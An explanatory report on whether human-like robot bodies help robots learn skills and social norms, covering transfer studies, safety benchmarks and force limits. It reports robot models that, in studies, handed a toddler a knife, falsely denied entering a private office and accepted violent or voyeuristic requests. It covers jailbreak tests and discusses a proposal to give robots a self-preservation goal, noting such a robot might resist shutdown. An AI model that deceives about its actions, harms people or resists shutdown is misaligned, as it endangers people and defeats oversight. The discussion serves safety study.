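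The kinds of mistakes the robots made give a better idea of what they learned. Kareer and colleagues divided failures into errors of reasoning, such as putting an object in the wrong place, and errors of dexterity, such as missing a grasp. On the dresser task, the human video cut reasoning errors from 62 to 23 percent, while dexterity errors rose from 12 to 26 percent, perhaps because the robot more often got far enough to make them. On the spice rack, reasoning errors fell from 39 to 6 percent and dexterity errors only from 29 to 23 percent. In egg sorting, by contrast, dexterity errors fell from 43 to 15 percent and reasoning errors hardly changed.

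Most of what transferred depends very little on having a human shape, since any robot with an arm can learn from video that hair clips go in the organizer. If resembling a human helps, it should help most with dexterity, where these gripper robots gained least.

### When human video replaces robot data

On the egg-sorting and dresser tasks, a policy trained on human video did nearly as well as one trained on a comparable amount of data from the target robot. But on table clearing it scored 25 percent, compared with 65 percent for the policy trained on robot data.

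These two figures don't conflict with the rise from 53 to 63 percent, because they come from a different comparison. The policy that scored 53 percent trained on robot recordings of a similar job, and the one that scored 63 percent trained on the same recordings plus human video of the new objects. The policy that scored 25 percent trained on human video alone. Robot recordings of a similar job therefore helped more than human video of the exact job, and human video was most useful as a supplement.

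Kareer and colleagues don't explain why table clearing was harder to learn from people than the other tasks. One possibility is that the robot data already covered picking up eggs but not kitchen tools, which need new grips. The video contained no information about opening and closing a gripper, so it could show where a whisk should go but not how two jaws should hold it.

The researchers also collected 400 recordings (about seven and a half hours) of the new table-clearing task on a UR5, a different make of robot arm. Like the human data, these recordings improved the ARX robots' performance, but less than data from an ARX did. The mismatch between the two robot arms had much the same effect as the mismatch between a robot and a person.

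Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes building humanoids as one way to align robots with people, alongside masking parts of the images or converting the human hands in them into robot hands. The company thinks such methods can make transfer easier but tend to be less general. Its experiments support the idea that a policy can learn from people without these methods, but none of them measured a loss of generality in a humanoid. Physical Intelligence also has a stake in the conclusion, because it builds one model for many kinds of robot.

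### The same human data on different bodies

*EgoVerse*, by Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, comes closer to testing the body itself. It used the same pool of human recordings and testing rules with three robots. One had two upright ARX arms with grippers. Another had ARX arms mounted on a shoulder-like frame, which gave it a more human reach. The third was a Unitree G1 with two six-DoF hands.

Human data improved scores by up to 30 percent, in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and on most tasks every robot improved. The exception was packing a grocery bag, where the upright arms and the G1 improved but the shoulder-mounted arms got worse, even though they were arranged more like a person's than the upright ones. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that the limits of that robot forced its operators to pack the bag differently from people, so the robot and human recordings conflicted. If so, it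 matters more whether a robot can do a task the way people do than whether its body looks human.

The study can't rank the three bodies, because the robots also differed in their cameras, controllers, demonstration speeds and starting positions. It does qualify the results from Kareer and colleagues. Eight hours of varied human recordings helped little without about two more hours of human recordings made in the same setting as the robot's. The policy in this study was fairly small and had no broad robot pretraining, so the matched recordings may have partly substituted for the kind of pretraining π0.5 had.

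In *Human2Dex*, Zhang, Li and Luo (2026) compared two robot hands more directly. They recorded people's bare hands with wrist cameras and converted the recordings into training data for each hand, without robot demonstrations. Across six tasks, the Linker O6, which has six independently driven joints, succeeded in 109 of 120 trials, while the Wuji hand, which has 20 such joints, succeeded in 97. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in 40.

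This comparison doesn't prove that simple hands learn better from people, because each hand had its own retargeting method and its own policies. The conversion mattered far more than the choice of hand. With the original human data and unconverted images, the two hands together succeeded in 26 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent with the full method.

Results from simulation also show little difference between hands when software adapts the movement to each one. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) describes a method that starts from one human demonstration and finds suitable grasps for each hand. It succeeded in 94.6 to 96.8 percent of trials on four combinations of arm and hand. *Demo2Skill* (2026) reports a success rate of 83.3 percent for each of three hands. The identical figures suggest that the set of tasks was too small to reveal a modest difference.

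Moving a finished policy to a new hand is much harder. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) describes a grasping policy trained on several arms and hands. Without retraining, the policy had an average success rate of 17 percent on four new hands. On grippers, where software converted the gap between a virtual thumb and finger into a jaw opening, the rate was 8 to 17 percent. A survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), explains why even human-like hands are not interchangeable. A human hand has about 27 DoF, while robot hands have 6 to 24 controllable DoF spread over three to five fingers, and their thumbs and proportions differ. Data from one humanoid can therefore be poorly suited to training another, even if both resemble people.

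Grippers do differ more from human hands than human-shaped robot hands do. In *ART* (2026), a gripper that used human knowledge of where to hold objects, without adjustment, succeeded in 58 percent of 480 physical trials. Methods that learned to correct that knowledge for the robot did much better, and the human knowledge was most useful for kinds of object that had no robot labels. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives one reason the correction is necessary. People wrap their hands round parts of objects that are too wide for some grippers, so a good place for a person to hold may be impossible for the robot.

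A human-like hand also makes it easier to convert video of people into video of robots. *H2R-Bench* (2026) tested 11 video-generating models on this task, using the same 120 clips. Nine models scored higher when the robot had a many-fingered hand than when it had a gripper, and the average gain across all 11 was 3.3 points. This comparison isolates the shape of the hand unusually well, but it involved no physical robots, so the effect on a policy could be smaller or zero.

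### More video helps the wrist most

If human-like fingers help a robot learn from people, adding human video should improve its finger movements. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with many-fingered hands in *EgoStudy*. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1 percent of a pool of about 1,850 hours to all of it.

The extra video reduced errors in predicting wrist position. On data from a real two-handed robot, the error fell by about 20 percent for a VLA and 19 percent for a world-action model, which also predicts the next frames of video. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position showed no consistent improvement. So most of the benefit was in wrist position, a part of the movement that a gripper robot shares with a person.

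Yuan and colleagues suggest two causes. The robot's hand differs from a human one, and software makes mistakes when it tracks human fingers. A more human hand would reduce only the first problem. The much larger experiment by Zheng and colleagues did find that finger data helped, even for the G1's three-fingered hand, so 1,850 hours may be too little.

Task success also improved only modestly. In simulated kitchens, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent and the world-action model's from 39.6 to 45.4 percent. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so either gap could arise by chance about one time in five, although both models improved.

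### One walking policy for a thousand bodies

Training on many bodies has so far worked better for walking than for fingers. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs and different limb lengths, numbers of knees and joint limits. A separate policy learned to walk on each robot by trial and error, and one network then learned to imitate all of these policies. The network receives a description of every joint, so it can be run on a body it has never trained on.

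The researchers held back a fifth of the robot bodies for testing. Training on all the remaining bodies, rather than 5 percent of them, roughly doubled the score on unseen bodies in the best cases. The improvement levelled off at about 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. Recording more data from a few bodies helped much less. With only 5 percent of the bodies, the score hardly improved after the first fourfold increase in data.

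The final policy also controlled two real robots without further training. Unitree's four-legged Go2 walked over grass, gravel and cobblestones. The H1, a humanoid, walked on a flat laboratory floor but followed its commands less well. These results cover only walking, not handling objects, and all the training was on flat ground. They suggest that skills learned on other bodies transfer less easily to a new humanoid design than to a new four-legged one, probably because humanoids are less stable.

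### Variety, resemblance or a standard body

Researchers and companies can draw three different conclusions from this evidence about which body to build.

One argument is that varied data make the shape of the body matter less. Black and colleagues got wheeled robots to work in new homes, and Kareer and colleagues got gripper robots to learn from people once their pretraining was broad enough. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that, at 500 hours and above, models pretrained on human video beat models pretrained on equal hours of robot recordings in a benchmark of robot tasks, despite the difference between human and robot bodies. This is probably because an hour of people's lives contains more objects and places than an hour in a robot laboratory. However, none of this shows that a human-like robot would gain less from the same data. For example, a gripper robot that improves by 20 points might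 have improved by 30 with fingers.

The argument for a human-like body is that a closer match to people reduces the amount of robot data needed. The data from another arm, the matched recordings in *EgoVerse* and the trouble that grippers have with human grasps all show that mismatches make human data less useful to the robot. Handheld grippers reduce the mismatch by changing what the person grasps with instead of changing the robot's hand. But a many-fingered robot hand does not remove the need for robot data. In *SHAPE* (2026), a policy pretrained on human data and then trained on human demonstrations of each task, with no robot recordings of that task, succeeded in 21 of 60 trials. The same method with only robot pretraining succeeded in 4 of 60, so the human data helped, but the robot still failed in about two-thirds of trials.

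The saving on data also has to be weighed against the cost of the hardware. At the rates used earlier for an operator and a humanoid, an hour of teleoperation costs about 49 dollars, so a human-like hand that saved 100 hours of recording for a new task would bring a one-time saving of about 4,900 dollars. The many-jointed hand that Zhang Zhengtao described adds about 15 dollars to the cost of every hour the robot works. That would cancel the saving after about 330 hours with one hand, or after 20 minutes with a thousand robots working at once. Cheaper data is therefore a weak reason to buy expensive hands for a large fleet, unless the hands also let the robots do jobs that grippers can't, or last much longer than Zhang says they do.

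A company could also argue that the best body is the one it can build in the largest numbers. Identical robots can share everything they record, including commands, joint readings and any force measurements, without retargeting. A thousand robots working 4,000 hours a year would record four million hours, about 190 times as much as the human video in *EgoScale*. The best evidence for this argument is the gap between 65 and 25 percent in table clearing, which shows how much data from the same body can help. Egg sorting and the dresser are evidence against it, since human video did nearly as well there.

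This argument favours a standard body, but not necessarily a human one. A thousand identical wheeled robots with grippers could pool their data just as easily. The human shape has an advantage only if it can do more kinds of work, so that one design sells in larger numbers and collects more varied experience. Variety matters because a fleet that moves the same totes every day soon collects little new data.

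Companies such as Figure and Boston Dynamics also keep changing their robots' bodies, and after each change some of the fleet's data comes from a different robot. Punamiya and colleagues see human recordings as a way around this, because researchers can collect them now and choose the robot later. The fleet's owner might therefore want both human video for variety and the fleet's own recordings for precise control.

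### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed only one part of a robot's body at a time while keeping the model and the human data the same. The closest studies each changed something else as well.

| Study | Difference in the body | What else changed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Punamiya and colleagues | Arm mounting, hands, whole robot | Cameras, controllers, robot recordings |
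| Zhang and colleagues | 6 or 20 driven joints in the hand | Retargeting method and policies |
| Zheng and colleagues | 22-DoF or three-fingered hand | Arms, tasks, robot recordings |
| *H2R-Bench* | Hand or gripper in a video | No robot control |
| *DexFormer 2.0* | Several hands and grippers | Grippers used a virtual hand |

A controlled test could start with a wheeled humanoid that has five-fingered hands and a camera at head height. Researchers would make three other versions, one with grippers instead of hands, one with the camera at chest height and one with legs instead of wheels. Unitree already sells the upper body of its H2 on several bases, so some of the parts for comparing bases exist. Researchers would collect the same number of hours of teleoperation data with each version in the same places, then test all four in places, or with objects or tasks, that none of the data covered.

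Comparing final success rates would not be enough to show that a human-like body improves generalization, because a hand may simply be better at a job than a gripper. *CEI* (2026) illustrates this problem.

 

In that study, researchers transferred demonstrations to 16 different bodies, and a pair of human-like hands made by Fourier scored highest on all three tasks. The demonstrations came from a gripper, so similarity to the source can't explain the hands' scores. They probably scored highest because they were good at holding things.

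The test should therefore measure how much human video adds for each body. Let *S*(*b*, 1) be the success rate of body *b* with human video and *S*(*b*, 0) the rate without it. The benefit of human-like hands for learning from people is then:

*D* = [*S*(hand, 1) − *S*(hand, 0)] − [*S*(gripper, 1) − *S*(gripper, 0)]

If video raises the hand from 50 to 75 percent and the gripper from 60 to 75, both robots end up equally good, but *D* is 10 points in favour of the hand because the hand gained 25 points and the gripper gained 15. The same formula works for camera height and for legs.

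*D* is hard to measure precisely because it combines the random variation of four success rates. Reliably detecting a *D* of 15 points takes about 350 trials for each rate. Testing four bodies, each with and without video, would take 2,800 trials for one kind of generalization, or about 230 hours at five minutes a trial. Figure ran 840 trials for its two policies in the 30 homes, so a large company could run a test of this size.

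The choice of pretraining data could decide the test's result, because pretraining mostly on gripper arms would give the gripper version an advantage. Kareer and colleagues found that the value of human video depends on how varied the pretraining is, so researchers would need to run the whole test twice, once with narrow pretraining and once with broad, and include a fair share of data from each kind of hand both times.

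If variety in pretraining makes the body matter less, *D* should shrink towards zero as that variety increases. If resemblance to humans reduces the robot data needed, the human-like version should reach a given success rate with fewer teleoperated hours. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with half as many hours. Testing the fleet argument requires a separate experiment, in which one policy trains on 1,000 hours from a single body and another on 1,000 hours spread over several bodies. Both policies then control the single body in new homes.

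## Whether human norms transfer more easily to a human-like body

A robot that can clear tables in unfamiliar homes could still be unwelcome there if it breaks norms that its owners expect it to follow but don't think to mention. One argument for the human shape is that a robot would pick up these norms as it learns human movements.

Two errands show the strengths and weaknesses of that argument. Suppose the robot has cleared the table, and someone at the worktop asks it for the bread knife. It then carries clean sheets upstairs to a bedroom where a guest is lying down.

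When handing someone a knife, a considerate person offers the handle, keeps the edge away from both bodies, moves slowly and holds on until the other person has a grip. Apart from who is asking, nearly all of this norm is about how to move. Opening a bedroom door, however, takes the same movement whether the room is empty or a guest is undressing. Whether a robot should go in to change the sheets depends on what the guest has allowed, whether the sheets can wait, and the robot's role in the house, which a human-like body does not give it. A parent may walk in on a toddler, a hotel cleaner knocks, and another guest would probably not go in at all.

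A robot can learn norms by copying people's behaviour, by following instructions and rules given in language, or by being corrected when it gets something wrong. Body shape matters to a different degree in each case.

### Copying manners along with movements

If everyone in a set of recordings hands over a knife handle first, a policy that reproduces their movements will do the same, even if nobody has written the rule down or noticed it. This helps because people find it hard to put many norms of distance, speed and posture into words. The advantage is greatest for a robot that can make the same movements, so a human-like arm and hand should preserve more of these norms than a very different body would.

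A gripper can't turn a knife within its grasp as fingers can, but it can still offer someone the handle. It can pick the knife up by the blade, since the blade won't cut its metal jaws, or lay the knife on the worktop with the handle towards the person. Much of how people hold a knife protects their own skin, which the robot doesn't need to do. In this case, copying the result may preserve the norm better than copying the movement.

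The end of the handover is difficult for a robot hand of any shape. People loosen their grip as they feel the other person take the weight, and video doesn't record grip force. A robot that lets go too early drops the knife, and one that lets go too late makes the person pull on it.

Imitation learning also penalizes errors of the same size equally. A wrist that is ten degrees off gets the same penalty in training whether the robot is wiping a table or pointing a knife at someone's stomach. A policy can therefore be good at a task but do it unsafely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI for the physical world, cites SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues in which software checks safety rules throughout a simulated run. Tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks,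 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

The bedroom example shows a larger gap, because video rarely captures what people refrain from doing. Someone filming their chores who finds a guest asleep will leave the sheets outside and come back later, so the recording of the bed-making starts once the room is free. A large collection would contain thousands of people walking into bedrooms and very few turning back at the door, so a policy trained on it would have few examples from which to learn to turn back.

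The person in the video also has a different role from the robot. People who film chores at home are mostly residents, and residents don't knock on their own bedroom doors. A robot that copies them faithfully will behave as though it lived there. A more human-like body makes the copy more accurate, but it doesn't correct for this difference in role.

A company could partly fix this by choosing whom it films. Hotel cleaners and home carers work in other people's private rooms, so their habits are closer to what a household wants from a robot. The company would also have to keep clips of abandoned attempts instead of discarding them as failures. Teleoperation has a similar advantage, because a remote operator, like those at 1X, is a stranger working in someone's home and has to decide whether to enter a room. The recording includes that decision whatever the robot's shape.

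Even then, a policy needs some way to decline. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve agents built on vision-language models and five VLAs on the same scenes of household hazards. The agents choose from a short list of actions that includes refusing. A VLA only outputs arm movements, so doing nothing counted as its refusal. The VLAs with extra training for the test had seen the actions and targets in those scenes, but never with a hazard present. Most policies that learn by copying have similarly practised a task many times without ever meeting a reason to abandon it.

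### Movements that people can read

When a robot hands someone a knife, that person wants to know where the knife is going. People can often guess each other's intentions from how an arm starts to move, and they may be able to predict a robot's movements in the same way if its arm moves like theirs.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They distinguish predictable motion, which someone who already knows the goal would have expected, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out. Their model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. In a simplified form, an observer who has watched the robot's hand travel from its start *S* to a point *Q* judges each possible goal *G* like this:

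*P*(*G* | *Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*)·exp(−[*C*(*S*,*Q*) + *C*(*Q*,*G*) − *C*(*S*,*G*)])

*C* is the cost of moving between two points, and *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching *G* by way of *Q* instead of going straight there. The larger the hand's detour, the less plausible the goal becomes.

Suppose the person's open hand is 60 centimetres ahead of the robot's and 15 to the right, and a chopping board is equally far ahead and 15 centimetres to the left. Each five centimetres of travel adds one unit of penalty, and the observer at first considers both goals equally likely. If the robot moves in a straight line towards the person's hand, after 20 centimetres of forward travel the observer is about 67 percent sure the knife is for the person. If the robot first swings right until its hand is directly in line with the person's, the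 observer is about 88 percent sure at the same forward distance.

The swing makes the path about 65 centimetres long instead of 62. Someone who already knew the knife was for them would have expected the straight route, so the more legible path is less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can conflict. In Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), planning for these properties improved performance on a physical task that people and a robot did together, and the people reported more trust and comfort.

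The formula doesn't require a human-like arm, and an arm bolted to a worktop can swing to the right as well as a humanoid's can. Body shape enters through *C*, the observer's idea of what is efficient for this particular robot. People have a feel for the effort of moving an arm like their own, but much less idea what to expect of a wrist like Atlas's, which turns all the way round. For legibility, a human-like range of movement probably matters more than a human appearance.

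Later experiments, however, have found no single best way for a robot to show its intentions. With some robots, depending on how human-like they were, straight movements worked as well as exaggerated ones. It is also unclear whether people exaggerate their own movements for each other's benefit. If they don't, a policy that copies people won't learn legible motion, and engineers will have to plan it.

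Legible motion does little for the guest, who can't see a robot behind a closed door. Only a knock or a voice announces it.

### Rules in words

Language can convey norms that the recordings leave out. The instruction "Before entering a bedroom, knock, wait for an answer and treat silence as a no" works for a robot with legs, wheels or one arm. The robot's model still has to interpret the rule, recognize when it applies and act on it.

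Google DeepMind has built a series of safety tests called ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which gives a model a scene, context and an instruction, asks whether the instruction is desirable, and compares the answers with people's. In some runs the model also received a "constitution", a written list of rules such as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time, using rules that a model had generated.

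Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed this with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). They based its injury scenarios on reports from American emergency departments. The table shows how the models of September 2025 performed on it.

| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
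| Judge whether the risk is severe | The same | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge what a proposed action does to the risk | The same | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could still be after the action | The same | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to things that the robot's own limits allow | 164 pairs of a rule and an image | Broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

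The models were good at recognizing danger, worse at judging actions and worst at applying rules about a particular body. One such rule stated that the robot's gripper was a simple clamp and could not hold objects whose off-centre weight would make them rotate out of it. When asked for a safe place to grip the object in the picture, all three leading models chose an unsafe one. Overall, the models made the most errors on rules about the gripper's shape and type.

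This result gives some support to human-like hands. A model trained on text and photographs has learned a great deal about how people hold things, and more of that would be correct for a robot with similar hands. But Jindal and colleagues also gave a model extra training on only 200 pairs of rules and images, and it then broke fewer rules than any of the leading models. Such training is much cheaper than a new hand. A human-like body can also mislead a model, because a humanoid may be far stronger than a person and feels no pain from a hot pan.

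The tests have since moved closer to real control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that supervises a VLA. For example, it tests whether the model refuses to issue unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's supervising model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. That rule is sensible for a robot moving crates, but a robot that followed it strictly could never hand anyone a knife. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and the model has to judge when they apply.

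The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. It measures whether a robot's model can resist unsafe requests disguised as routine ones, such as taking "the bread tool" to a person who turns out to be two years old. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's figures of 99.5 percent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon and 82 percent for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google DeepMind did not present the 99.5 percent as a score on the new benchmark. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who kept trying would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts.

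### Knowing a rule and acting on it

Good answers about a situation don't guarantee good behaviour in it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues put the five latest generally available Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 runs of another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

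Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results are not estimates of how often a household robot would misbehave. They show that a written test can give far too good an impression of a model. The models failed mainly because they often did not understand their surroundings, and a more human-like body would not obviously change that. The office result adds honesty afterwards to the norm about private rooms, so a robot that enters the bedroom by mistake should tell the guest.

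Outright refusals are also rare when a model controls real robot arms. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, describes a test called RoboHarm, which gave three policies control of two-armed robots and asked for five deliberately dangerous tasks. In 300 trials, the testers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of which came from one policy refusing one task. If the trials were spread evenly across policies and tasks, that policy refused the task every time.

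The harm can also be aimed at particular people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2024), later published in the International Journal of Social Robotics, tested language models for discrimination and unlawful behaviour. The tests covered tasks that robots might do around people, such as deciding how close to stand, choosing a facial expression, performing a rescue or helping at home. Lindahl's summary for Carnegie Mellon University (2025) lists helping in a kitchen and assisting an older person among the scenarios. Hundt and colleagues based the harmful requests on research and FBI reports about abuse that uses technology, such as stalking with hidden trackers and cameras. Some prompts asked for the harm openly and others only implied it.

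Every model failed, and several accepted the idea of brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers or photographing someone in the shower without consent. The models are now several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about today's. The tasks are still useful for thinking about how a robot's body affects which norms apply to it. A humanoid with a face and gestures can insult people in ways a parcel sorter can't, such as standing pointedly far from one customer or looking disgusted by another, so it has more norms to follow.

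None of these tests puts one model into several bodies and compares how well it follows norms. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had much of the setup for such a comparison. It gave several language models control of a simulated humanoid, a simulated four-legged robot, a robotic arm and a real four-legged Unitree Go2, but it measured what the models could do. Google DeepMind's newest VLA can also control both a full humanoid and a pair of fixed arms with grippers. Researchers could give both robots the knife errand, with an adult or a toddler asking, and count how often each one used the right movement and how often it correctly declined. If the human-like body helps, it should improve the movement and hardly affect the refusals.

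### Correction by the people in the house

No list of rules will cover every household, so a robot has to learn some norms from the people who live there. If it hands someone a knife blade-first, that person can turn its wrist by hand, take over by teleoperation, or tell it what to do differently.

With the knife, one correction teaches the robot nearly everything it needs to learn, because the error and its remedy are both in the movement. A human-like arm makes the correction slightly easier, since the person can demonstrate with their own arm and can roughly predict what pushing on the elbow will do. It matters more that the arm yields when pushed, which arms of any shape can do. Legible motion also helps, because a person who can see early where the knife is going has more time to stop it.

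Corrections are much less informative at the bedroom door. If the guest shouts "Get out!", the robot may have failed to knock, come at the wrong hour, walked in on someone undressing or entered a room that is always private. The shout fits all four explanations equally well, and each implies a different way to behave the next morning. The robot could ask once it was outside, or it could wait for more corrections and annoy the guest each time.

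The number of possible situations makes permissions hard to teach by correction. A house with six rooms and five people, each of whom may be awake, asleep or undressed, presents 90 combinations of room, person and state, before counting visitors or the time of day. A few sentences from the owner could settle most of them, so language is a better way to teach permissions, though correction is better for teaching the feel of a movement.

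Permissions also don't transfer between households. A company can safely send every robot it sells a better way of passing a knife, but if it did the same with one family's relaxed attitude to open doors, the robots would offend other families. A robot has to store that kind of correction as a fact about one family, not as an improvement to its general behaviour.

A human-like body probably changes how people correct the robot. People often correct each other with a sigh, a glance at the door or a sudden silence, and they expect one hint to be enough. An owner who corrects a humanoid this way may think the matter is settled when the robot has recorded nothing. People don't give such hints to a vacuum cleaner, so they may give clearer instructions to a robot with a machine-like body.

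### What a human look leads people to expect

People's judgements of a robot also depend on how it looks. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a 2016 paper by Malle and Scheutz, reports three studies of a moral dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one person to save them. People blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but they blamed a robot in the same situation more for doing nothing.

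The researchers then varied the picture of the robot that accompanied the description. The reversal appeared with a mechanical-looking robot but not with a humanoid, which people judged much as they judged a human. This is fairly direct evidence that a human look leads people to apply human norms. But the study used written stories with pictures, and the choice in them is one that household robots are unlikely to face. People may react differently to a machine in front of them.

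If the results carry over to everyday settings, people would be especially hard on a mechanical-looking robot that saw a child reaching for a knife and did nothing. ASIMOV-2.0 tests the timing of such interventions by showing a model a short generated video and asking for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury. The best model's estimate was within 0.75 seconds of people's on average, an error that could easily be too large when a knife is falling.

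Later work shows that people don't simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot's decision more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. So a company can't learn what people want from a robot just by asking what they would want from a person, or by assuming that they want it to maximize the number of lives saved.

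A human look can also raise trust beyond what the robot deserves. Waytz and colleagues found in 2014 that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human traits, though a car's body does not resemble a person's. People can trust a robot too much even when it lacks a human shape. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot led people through a building that then filled with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed it, although it had just done a poor job of guiding half of them to a room.

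The risk with a humanoid is that people will infer one ability from another. Anyone old enough to fold a duvet neatly has also learned not to give a toddler a knife, but a robot can have the first skill without the second. Its owner might watch it make a bed, conclude that it is sensible and leave it alone in the kitchen with a child. People have less reason to make that inference about a machine that looks like an appliance, though the smoke experiment suggests that they may still trust it too much.

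### A body that can come to harm

Some researchers think that rules, recordings and corrections all miss what makes people careful, which is that people can be hurt themselves. The neuroscientists Kingston Man and Antonio Damasio made a proposal along these lines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Applied to norms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine usually pursues goals that somebody else gave it, so nothing is at stake for the machine itself.
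2. Outcomes matter to living things because they have to keep their bodies within a narrow range of conditions to survive. Biologists call this regulation homeostasis.
3. An intelligent machine should therefore have its own overall goal of self-preservation, in a body that can be damaged and can sense the damage. Soft materials suit this better than steel.
4. A machine that could be cut would have a reason of its own to be careful with knives, and perhaps some basis for understanding why other people are.

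The fourth step is the most doubtful. Vulnerability gives an animal a reason to protect itself, but many vulnerable animals are indifferent to the injuries of others. Engineers would have to separately build some link between the robot's own condition and other people's, and if they could do that, it is unclear what the vulnerability would add.

Self-preservation could also make a robot more dangerous. A machine whose overriding goal is to stay intact has a reason to resist being switched off, or to grab a bystander when it loses its balance. Asimov's laws put a robot's survival last, after preventing harm to people and obeying orders, while Man and Damasio's proposal makes it the foundation.

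Robots already regulate their own condition in a limited sense. A Unitree G1 shuts down when its joints overheat, and many robots return to a charger when the battery runs low, but people wouldn't call them considerate for this. A supporter could answer that these are fixed reactions to one or two numbers, and that a soft body with sensors throughout would have much more to regulate and could respond more flexibly. That is possible, but the difference would be one of degree.

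Language models provide evidence for both sides. They have no bodies, yet the best of them named the most likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. A critic can conclude that recognizing harm doesn't require a vulnerable body. A defender can respond that a model that handles the question well in writing still brought the toddler the knife, as a person might who knew the danger but didn't care. Bhamidipaty and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the models often misunderstood their surroundings. A model that hadn't noticed the person was a toddler would bring the knife even if it cared.

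Even if the proposal is right, it supports giving robots a vulnerable body, which need not be human-shaped. A soft robot shaped like an octopus would qualify, but a hard-shelled humanoid that can withstand heavy impacts on a factory floor would not. The proposal also offers little help with norms about entering a bedroom. A robot that a guest wakes to find beside the bed has violated the guest's privacy without causing physical injury, and a machine could have delicate skin without having any privacy of its own.

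## Safety limits on a strong machine that can fall

Most habits that keep people safe around each other depend on having a body that feels pain. A carer who grips a patient's arm too tightly feels the resistance, a porter who clips a colleague with a crate feels the jolt too, and someone who has been lifting all day slows down. Video and motion capture record the path of the hands but almost nothing of what the person feels, so a robot can copy a careful person's path exactly and still push with a force no careful person would use.

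Whether a workplace rule carries over to a robot depends on what the rule takes for granted about the worker.

| Rule for people | What it takes for granted | What happens with a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a hand on the stair rail | A body that can fall and a hand that grips | Carries over, if the hand can hold the robot's weight |
| Walk, don't run, indoors | A worker who can stop within a step | Carries over, probably with a lower speed limit |
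| Don't lift more than about 23 kg alone | A back that lifting can injure | The reason disappears, and tipping or dropping the load sets the limit |
| Ease off when you feel someone in the way | Touch, pain and muscles that give | Doesn't carry over unless engineers build it in |
| Take breaks | Tired people make mistakes | Doesn't carry over, since the robot makes the same mistake all day |

The human shape helps with the first rule, because a machine without hands can't use a rail. It does little for the last two. A worker who brushed a colleague's elbow while reaching for a tote would notice and reach differently the next time. A robot doing 60 moves an hour over two shifts could brush the same elbow 960 times a day, and limits on the force of a single contact don't account for that repetition.

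### A centimetre of error

Suppose a robot is lowering a plate to the table when someone slides a hand underneath. The policy still commands the original position, which is now one centimetre below the top of the hand. An arm that holds its commanded position behaves roughly like a spring, so it pushes with a force of

*F* = *K·x*

where *x* is the distance between the commanded position and the actual one, and *K* is the arm's stiffness. At 5,000 newtons per metre, an error of one centimetre produces 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. At 500 newtons per metre, it produces 5 newtons. The recorded path is the same in both cases.

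The best-known limits on such forces come from ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It sets them at about the point where pressure begins to hurt a healthy adult. The table gives the limits for a body part that a robot presses or traps, and the error at which each arm would reach them.

| Part of the body | Force limit | Error that reaches it at 5,000 N/m | At 500 N/m |
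|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 1.3 cm | 13 cm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 2.2 cm | 22 cm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 2.6 cm | 26 cm |
| Chest, hands and fingers | 140 N | 2.8 cm | 28 cm |
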